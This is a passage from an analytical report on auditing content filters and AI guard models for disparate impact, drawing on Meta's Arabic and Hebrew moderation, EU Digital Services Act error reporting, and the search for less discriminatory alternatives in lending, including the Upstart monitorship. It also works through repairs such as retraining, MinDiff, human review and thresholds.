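BSR found that Meta had removed too much in Arabic and too little in Hebrew. It attributed the second problem largely to "the lack of a Hebrew classifier", as quoted by IFEX, a network of free-expression groups. Meta did have a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic. The Intercept (2022) reported that some Arabic posts may also have gone to reviewers who did not know the dialect. Users whose posts Meta wrongly removed accumulated "false" strikes, which reduced the visibility of their later posts.

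A contractor's employee added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a block list because an armed group, the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, uses the name, according to the Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users*. Al-Aqsa is also the name of a mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam. The error resembles a mistake safety filters make when text mentions an identity group. BSR found several instances of unintentional bias but no intentional bias. That is close to a finding of disparate impact, although BSR applied human rights standards rather than discrimination law.

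Lawfare reported that Meta promised to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, said it was assessing six, and declined one. Meta has since added a classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew. This addresses missed abuse in Hebrew and narrows the gap between the languages, but it doesn't help Arabic speakers whose harmless posts are removed by the Arabic classifier.

### What counts as an error in Europe

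The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish twice-yearly indicators of accuracy and error for their automated moderation, broken down by official EU language. Companies at first chose their own formats, which made the reports hard to compare. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

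"Error" has several meanings in European statistics on moderation. In the European Commission's figures on appeals, an error is a decision that a platform reversed after a user complained. The Commission reports that platforms have reversed about 50 million, or 30 per cent, of the 165 million decisions that users have contested since the Act gave them the right to appeal. Users can also go to an outside dispute body, and an error is then a decision that body disagrees with. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes over content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

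Neither percentage is a false positive rate, because both cover only contested decisions, which are more likely to be wrong than the rest, and both combine human and automated decisions. The errors the dispute bodies found may include missed abuse as well as wrongful removals. Appeals Centre Europe, which covers six platforms, also hears complaints about content that a platform has left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and Davies (2026) reported its conclusion that platforms were failing to enforce their own rules on hate speech.

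A platform that counted only successful appeals as errors could improve its figures by making appeals harder. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 posts in each of two languages, and 1,000 of the blocks in each language are mistakes. Half of the wrongly blocked users appeal in one language, but only a tenth do in the other, where the appeal form is badly translated. If all these appeals succeed, the platform records 500 errors in the first language and 100 in the second. The recorded error rate is then five times as high in the first language, even though the actual rate is the same in both.

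Platforms can also avoid errors by writing broader rules. In the first half of 2025, 99 per cent of moderation decisions enforced platforms' own terms rather than the law. If those terms prohibit all discussion of sex, removing a sex educator's post counts as correct. An error rate measures how accurately a filter applies a policy, so an auditor must also examine the policy.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

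The new common format includes accuracy, precision and recall for each service and language, according to Maynard, whose website explains the reports. Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are correct, precision the share of blocks that are correct, and recall the share of harmful items that the filter catches. The false positive rate is not one of these three measures.

Its absence matters, as we can see if we treat the two groups of texts in the invented filter example from the start of this report as posts in two languages.

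| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 88.0% |
| Precision | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| Recall | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| **False positive rate** | 5% | 10% |

The filter has slightly higher precision in language B, the same recall in both languages, and somewhat lower accuracy in B. None of these measures shows that the filter is twice as likely to block a harmless post in B.

A reader can recover the missing rate with some algebra. Let *a* be accuracy, *p* precision and *r* recall. The share of posts that are harmful is

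*h* = (1 − *a*) ÷ [(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*],

and the false positive rate is

*f* = *h* × *r* × (1 − *p*) ÷ [*p* × (1 − *h*)].

For language B, *h* is 0.12 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.2 and *f* is 0.1, as in the table. This calculation works only if the platform calculated all three figures from the same representative sample, including posts the filter let through. A platform that rechecks only blocked posts can calculate precision, but it can't know how much abuse it missed or how many harmless posts got through.

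Checking errors also requires people who can read the posts. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a study of platforms' reports published by the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science, found that LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had no Danish-speaking moderators. Such a platform could translate posts or hire outside reviewers, but translation may lose the slang and irony on which a decision depends.

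The breakdown by language has two further gaps. The Act does not require separate figures for Arabic, Hebrew or Turkish, which are not official EU languages, so a fully compliant report could omit the problem BSR found. Figures by language also reveal little about whom the posts concern. If a filter wrongly blocked many German posts about Islam, the published error rate for German might hardly change, because those posts would be a small part of the total.

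### Who measures, and who can check

The three duties differ most in who calculates the figure and whether it has to reach a particular level.

| | New York hiring audits | Meta housing settlement | EU error reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures | An auditor hired by the employer | Meta, with a reviewer that it paid | The platform |
| Population | Candidates whom the tool assessed | Users who fit an advertisement's targeting | Content subject to automated moderation |
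| How people or texts are grouped | Candidates' sex and race | Sex from profiles, race estimated | Official EU language |
| Pass mark | None | Limits of 10% and 5% for set shares of advertisements | None |
| Main ways to game it | Treat the tool as outside the law, or choose favourable data | Repeat impressions, neglect large advertisements, or level down | Define errors narrowly, or discourage appeals |

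An independent auditor is little protection when the company chooses the data. Guidehouse followed the agreed procedure carefully, but under that procedure it worked from Meta's totals. Facebook's European figures sometimes include data from Meta's other services because the company could not always separate them (Meta, 2025). The auditor of a filter should draw its own sample of blocked and unblocked texts and have them labeled by people who do not know which ones the filter blocked.

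Meta had to meet fixed targets and did, while New York's employers and Europe's platforms can publish a bad figure and carry on. But a fixed target encourages a company to concentrate on whatever the formula counts. Meta's system reduced the gap in impressions while reaching fewer people. Neither Meta's compliance reports nor Guidehouse's reviews had to disclose this, and outsiders discovered it using $20 advertisements.

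Outside researchers can check filters in a similar way. They can submit labelled texts to a filter and compare its decisions with the operator's published error rates, much as Hartmann and colleagues did with five commercial services. The operator should not see the texts in advance, or it could tune the filter to them. The law would also have to protect the testers, since a company's terms of service may forbid them to submit thousands of insulting texts.

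## The search for a less discriminatory alternative, in lending and in filters

An audit can show that a filter blocks more harmless texts about one group than about another, but not, on its own, that the operator could have done better. The last step of a disparate impact case, the search for a less discriminatory alternative, addresses that question. Courts have seldom had to decide what counts as such an alternative. Some lenders have more experience because they have tested their credit models for discrimination for years.

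### Equal accuracy, unequal effects

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, give an example of a traditional alternative. A lender that looks at gross income puts elderly applicants at a disadvantage, because gross income ignores differences in tax rates. The lender can instead give extra weight to untaxed income. An analyst can find such a fix by examining one input at a time, but this rarely works for a complex model with many inputs.

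The newer approach compares whole models. Training a model involves choices that hardly affect its accuracy, such as which variables to include and which random numbers to start from. The resulting models mostly agree on the easy applicants and disagree on the borderline ones, so they can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. The two hypothetical models below each wrongly deny 100 of 1,000 creditworthy applicants.

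| Creditworthy applicants denied | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60 of 800 = 7.5% | 80 of 800 = 10% |
| Black | 40 of 200 = 20% | 20 of 200 = 10% |
| All | 100 of 1,000 = 10% | 100 of 1,000 = 10% |

If the two models also approve the same number of people who later default, a lender has no financial reason to prefer Model 1. Model 2 closes the gap, though partly by wrongly denying 20 fewer Black applicants and 20 more white ones.

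Black and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that because of multiplicity, nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative. They want the law to make companies search for it, since plaintiffs are badly placed to search and defendants have had little incentive to. They see little sense in calling a model "necessary" if the company could have found an equally accurate and less harmful one with reasonable effort. This duty to search would move part of the third step of the disparate impact test, which Title VII leaves to the plaintiff, into the second.

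### What a search can guarantee

Gillis and colleagues turn the search into a mathematical problem. In lending, denying someone who would have repaid is like blocking a harmless text, and approving someone who defaults is like missing a harmful one. An alternative counts only if neither of its error rates, measured over all applicants, is higher than the current model's. Equal accuracy would not be enough, because a model could replace ten wrongful denials with ten bad loans, which cost the lender far more, and still be just as accurate.

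Within those limits, their method looks for the model with the smallest gap between groups. Because it covers every possibility, it either finds a better model or proves that none exists. On real consumer finance data, Gillis and colleagues found less discriminatory alternatives across a range of prediction tasks.

The proof applies only to linear models, which add up weighted inputs, and to the population in the data. Guard models are far more complicated, so an operator whose search fails can say only that it found no alternative. The definition also limits total errors rather than errors within each group, so it would accept Model 2 in the table even though that model would deny loans to a larger number of creditworthy white applicants.

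Gillis and colleagues reject one mathematically convenient alternative, a model that makes some decisions at random, because an applicant who was denied could apply again. The objection is even stronger for a chatbot, because a user can resubmit a blocked prompt in a second.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) concludes that a purely quantitative definition is inadequate and that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness. For example, suppose a filter wrongly blocks ten harmless sentences about Muslims in a test set, and an engineer writes an exception for those ten exact sentences. On that test set, the new filter has a smaller gap between groups and misses no additional abuse, but the exception doesn't help with any other sentence. An auditor therefore has to test alternatives on texts that nobody used to build them, and still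 has to judge whether the change is sensible.

The same researchers identify mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a company can search, but call these limits "weak" in a formal sense. A company could not reasonably use them to excuse not searching at all.

### How lenders search

*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), by the research group Upturn and several academics, draws on 35 interviews with people who work in or around fair lending. Many said their firms look for an alternative when a model fails the firm's own test for disparate impact. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2 per cent of the best. Other firms searched much less thoroughly. One participant complained that regulators had provided "no concrete, crispy, guidance". The paper reports that firms' chances of finding an alternative varied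 with their methods.

Most searches for a less discriminatory alternative vary the settings of one type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls this a vertical search and proposes adding a horizontal search, which compares different types of model. Its test case is mortgage lending. A company that buys its filter and can't retrain it may only be able to search horizontally, by comparing rival products.

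### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public record of a search for a less discriminatory alternative concerns Upstart, an online lending platform. Its machine learning model uses information about borrowers' education, among other inputs, to predict whether they will default or repay early. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center reported that using such data could disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges, which Upstart disputed. That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, as independent monitor.

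The monitor looked for alternatives whenever a group's approval rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's and the gap was statistically significant. It described this as a more conservative version of the four-fifths rule. Black applicants' approval rate was below the 90% threshold. The firm found no evidence that any single variable was a proxy for race, so removing a suspect variable would not have fixed the disparity.

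*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of four reports by Relman Colfax, describes how the firm built and compared alternative models. The firm measured each model's prediction error in points on a confidential scale. To see how much this figure depended on chance, it tested Upstart's model on five different portions of the data. The standard error of the average was 10 points, so a repeat of the exercise would land within 10 points of the first result about 68 per cent of the time. The firm was prepared to recommend any alternative whose average error fell within that range, as long as it did not create or worsen significant disparities for other groups, and two candidates stood out.

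| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Additional prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Within the 10-point range? | Yes | No |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |

The firm would probably have recommended Model 2, which was practically as good as the existing model at predicting default alone. But Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the firm instead recommended using the method for future updates. If a search takes longer than the time between updates, it finds an alternative to a model the company no longer uses. Filters, which vendors update often, would have the same problem unless the search were part of every update.

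### How much worse may an alternative be?

Upstart accepted nearly all the recommendations, but not the range for prediction error. The parties never resolved this dispute, according to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024).

Upstart preferred to run both models on the same data and measure the difference between them directly. This is the better way to find out whether one model is less accurate. Suppose an alternative is five points worse on every portion of the data, and both models' errors vary by ten points between portions because some borrowers are harder to predict. The five-point difference is still real, because the variation affects both models alike.

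Relman Colfax replied that a real difference can be too small to matter. In one experiment, an alternative was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the period used for training, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The firm was cautious about this result because information about the later loans had influenced the choice of variables. Its stronger argument was that developers tune the existing model to do well on the company's chosen measure, so almost any alternative looks slightly worse by that measure. A company that requires an alternative to perform exactly as well will rarely adopt one, and its testing could become "window-dressing".

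That is right, but the monitor's range is a strange way to decide what matters, because statistical uncertainty shrinks as the data grow. With the 15 or more portions that Upstart normally used, Relman Colfax put the range at about 5 points, which Model 2 would only just have met. With still more data, the same model would have failed, even though its effects on borrowers and profits would have been the same. The estimated 3.6 per cent loss of profit is more relevant to a business need, and Upstart could point out that investors who lose money will invest elsewhere. But even that estimate depended on the existing model's predictions being correct, and the firm knew they were not.

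Some other lenders use a more practical standard. If they would keep a model in service until its performance had dropped by 5 per cent, they accept a less discriminatory alternative that performs up to 5 per cent worse. The same reasoning applies to filters. An operator that switched to a cheaper guard model and tolerated one more missed threat in every hundred can hardly justify rejecting a fairer model that misses the same number.

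Upstart later adopted adversarial debiasing, in which a second model looks for disparities in the first and feeds them back to correct it. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* presents the search for alternatives as a priority from the company's earliest days. But Upstart, citing the new method's operating costs, planned to use it to reduce disparate impact only when an approval ratio fell below 0.80. For ratios between 0.80 and 0.90, it planned to use an older method. The monitor wanted Upstart to use the better method throughout.

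### The federal credit rule since July 2026

Federal law now gives lenders less reason to search for less discriminatory alternatives. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in all types of credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised disparate impact from 1977 under the name "effects test", according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The CFPB (2026), the federal consumer finance regulator, removed the test in a final rule effective 21 July 2026. The agency has stopped using disparate impact to enforce the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). Two years earlier, Gillis and colleagues wrote that regulators expected lenders to look for such alternatives.

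The agency pointed out that the Supreme Court has not allowed disparate impact claims under every discrimination law, as the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine notes in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026). It is uncertain whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). It was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

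The rule does not amend the Fair Housing Act or repeal state law. The Act covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under it in 2015. A mortgage lender therefore still has a legal reason to search for a less discriminatory alternative, but a federal disparate impact claim against a company that makes personal loans has become much harder to make.

### Repairs for a filter

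An operator who wants to narrow a gap in wrongful blocks can change the filter, its inputs, or what happens after a block.

| Change | How it could help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The filter lets more borderline texts through | More missed abuse |
| Training data | The model sees harmless texts about the group, or better labels | Labelling and retraining |
| Training penalty | The model learns to score harmless texts about each group alike | Retraining, and often some accuracy |
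| Added context | The filter sees the conversation, the type of forum or a fuller policy | Less privacy, slower decisions |
| Human review | People reverse wrongful blocks | Wages, delay and reviewers' own mistakes |
| Another vendor's filter | The new model makes different errors | The price of switching, and perhaps new gaps |

Early research on retraining concerned classifiers much simpler than today's guard models. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon and colleagues (2018) studied comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in about 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments, so a model could learn to treat it as a sign of toxicity. The researchers added harmless sentences containing such words, taken from Wikipedia articles, to the training data. This reduced the differences in false positive rates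 between identity words by more than a quarter and barely changed the model's overall ability to separate toxic from harmless comments. OpenAI's published template for hate speech lacks harmless sentences of this kind.

Google's MinDiff, which Prost and colleagues described in 2019, changes the training objective instead. A model normally learns by reducing its prediction errors. MinDiff adds a penalty that grows as the scores for two sets of harmless texts, such as those that mention a group and those that don't, move apart:

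training objective = prediction error + *λ* × difference between the two sets of scores.

The developer chooses *λ*, the weight given to the penalty. A value of zero gives the ordinary model, and a larger value usually narrows the gap but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Prost and colleagues measured this trade-off on an academic data set and reported improvements in two large commercial systems. The penalty shrinks whenever the groups' scores move closer together, even if the model has only become less accurate for the better-served group. An auditor should therefore compare each group's error rate before and after the penalty is applied to rule out this kind of levelling down.

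*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou et al., 2021) tested existing methods for removing false associations between toxicity and swear words, identity mentions and African American English, and found that none worked well. Many of the associations came from the human labels, which the methods left in place. Correcting the labels for dialect worked better, even when a machine did it. By the same logic, a penalty like MinDiff's can't help with texts that annotators have wrongly labelled harmful, since it applies only to texts labelled harmless.

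Operators can sometimes adjust newer guard models by rewriting their instructions, which costs far less than retraining. But when researchers told ShieldGemma to permit reclaimed slurs, its scores for derogatory posts fell as well. Retraining can also make a model less safe. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 1,100 dangerous medical queries. Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 1.6 per cent of them, while UltraMedical, a version adapted for medicine, gave unsafe answers to 61.2 per cent. These were chat models, not filters, but the result is a reason to repeat every safety test after retraining, including tests for faults the retraining wasn't meant to affect.

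The effects of human review are easier to estimate. Suppose people review every text blocked by the hypothetical filter from the start of this report, and judge nine in ten correctly. The false positive rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent for texts about group B, and from 5 to 0.5 per cent for texts about the other group. Reviewers also release a tenth of the harmful texts that the filter had caught, so the miss rate rises from 20 to 28 per cent for both groups. Texts about group B are still twice as likely to be wrongly blocked, but the difference between the groups falls from five percentage points to half a point.

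### An easy choice between filters

The simplest search compares existing products, as the plaintiffs in Camdenton did with five other school filters. In the medical study, Li and colleagues included four guard models and found that they prevented some unsafe answers, but their blocking was brittle and they seldom steered users towards safe help. The study's queries all call for refusal, caution or redirection, so an auditor would have to pair them with harmless medical questions to measure how often a guard also blocks harmless ones.

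Suppose two filters each block 98 per cent of dangerous queries, but the first also blocks 6 per cent of harmless questions and the second only 1 per cent. The second is equally effective and makes fewer wrongful blocks, so the operator can't call the first necessary unless the second is much slower, more expensive or worse at something else the operator needs.

This comparison does not break results down by group, so it does not yet identify a less discriminatory alternative. The second guard's few errors might all concern transgender health. But if no group's rate of wrongful blocks exceeds 1 per cent, no gap between groups can exceed one percentage point, and the search ends without anyone deciding how much weight to give missed harm.

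### A hard choice, with a price

The fairer filter usually misses a little more harmful content. In the table, the current filter is the one from the start of this report. Both it and the alternative are invented.

| | Current filter | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts blocked, group A | 45 of 900 = 5% | 36 of 900 = 4% |
| Harmless texts blocked, group B | 80 of 800 = 10% | 40 of 800 = 5% |
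| Harmful texts missed, group A | 20 of 100 = 20% | 22 of 100 = 22% |
| Harmful texts missed, group B | 40 of 200 = 20% | 44 of 200 = 22% |
| **All wrongful blocks** | 125 | 76 |
| **All missed harmful texts** | 60 | 66 |

The alternative avoids 49 wrongful blocks but misses six more harmful texts. It would not qualify under Gillis and colleagues' definition, because one of its error rates is higher. Under the Upstart monitor's approach, whether it qualifies would depend on the size of the test. The two-point rise in the miss rate would be acceptable with 300 harmful texts, where the standard error of the current filter's miss rate is 2.3 percentage points, but not with 30,000, where the standard error is 0.23 points.

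An explicit price avoids this. Let one missed harmful text do as much damage as *k* wrongful blocks. The total damage is

*k* × missed harmful texts + wrongful blocks.

If *k* is 5, the current filter scores 425 (5 × 60 + 125) and the alternative scores 406 (5 × 66 + 76), so the operator should switch. If *k* is 10, the current filter scores 725 and the alternative scores 736, so the operator should keep the current filter. The two scores are equal when *k* is 49 ÷ 6, or about 8.2.

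The benefits are uneven. Group B has 40 fewer wrongful blocks but four more missed texts, which count as 20 wrongful blocks if each is weighted at five. Group A has nine fewer wrongful blocks but two more missed texts, which count as ten, so it ends up very slightly worse off. An auditor who looked only at the total for both groups would not notice group A's loss.

No formula can supply the right price, and people who write harmless posts may set it lower than people who receive threats. But an operator has often set one already without saying so. Gillis and colleagues show that a lender which would lose *L* on a default and earn *R* in interest maximises its profit by approving anyone whose chance of repaying is at least *L* ÷ (*L* + *R*). With a possible loss of $1,000 and interest of $200, that is 83 per cent. By the same reasoning, a filter should block a text when the probability that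 it is harmful exceeds

1 ÷ (1 + *k*).

Treating a missed threat as 5 times as bad as a blocked joke implies a blocking threshold of 0.17, and treating it as 10 times as bad implies a threshold of 0.09. An operator that blocks at 0.5 is acting as if the two errors were equally bad, so it can't reject a fairer filter on the ground that a missed threat is 10 times as bad. This argument works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, which an auditor would have to check.

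### Separate thresholds and *Ricci*

An operator could close the current filter's gap without a new model by raising the threshold only for texts about group B. In hiring, using different cut-off scores for different races would be disparate treatment.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, New Haven threw out every firefighter's exam results and still lost, so an employer can also be liable without using separate cut-offs. But the Supreme Court said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance.

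On that distinction, collecting better training data before a release is much safer than overriding decisions for one group afterwards. The line is less clear for filters than for exams, because every filter update comes after one set of results and before the next. The firefighters had also studied for months for promotions that the city then withheld, and nobody loses anything comparable when a filter lets through a harmless post about Ramadan.

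Credit law makes a similar distinction. Relman Colfax explains that under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, a lender generally may not use race or a close proxy for it as a variable in its model. A close proxy is a variable that helps predict repayment solely or largely because it is correlated with race. The monitor's search used estimates of race to compare finished models, but no model received an applicant's race as an input. A penalty like MinDiff's likewise needs group labels during training but not when the filter makes decisions.

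Lawyers disagree about whether that is enough. Chien and colleagues cite scholars who regard race-aware systems as unlawful disparate treatment and others who accept them with safeguards. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate impact rules, arguing that they push lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This argument poses little legal risk to a lender that chooses the more accurate of two models and finds that it is also fairer, but more to one that gives up accuracy solely to change the racial mix of its borrowers, especially now that the Justice Department is raising constitutional objections.

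### Adjusting for a word

Most filters have no data on a writer's race or religion. A higher threshold for texts that contain the word "Muslim" applies equally to a Muslim student, a Christian neighbour and a hostile stranger. Such a threshold does not depend on who the writer is, which is the main reason to think it is not disparate treatment of writers. The word is also a poor proxy for the writer's religion. Similarly, in the earlier medical chatbot example, most of the blocked questions about transgender health came from people who were not transgender.

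The difference shrinks when the wording reveals who the writer is. A rule for texts containing "as a Black woman, I" would sort mostly by race and sex, and so would a rule for a group's name on a forum that only members of that group use. A court might also ask why the operator adopted the rule, and the operator would have a better answer if it pointed to records of the filter's errors than if it said it wanted equal flag rates.

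The people written about have a separate complaint. Suppose a higher threshold for texts about group B halves its false positive rate to 5 per cent but raises its miss rate from 20 to 30 per cent. The filter then lets through 40 more harmless texts and 20 more abusive ones, while protection for group A stays the same. Members of group B could fairly say that the operator now tolerates abuse of them that it would block if aimed at anyone else. They would be worse off overall if missing an abusive text did more than twice as much harm as blocking a harmless one.

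Some other repairs avoid both problems. The alternative filter in the table applies one threshold to every text and cuts group B's wrongful blocks by the same 40, but it misses four additional texts instead of 20. An operator defending a word-based threshold would first have to explain why it could not use a filter like that.
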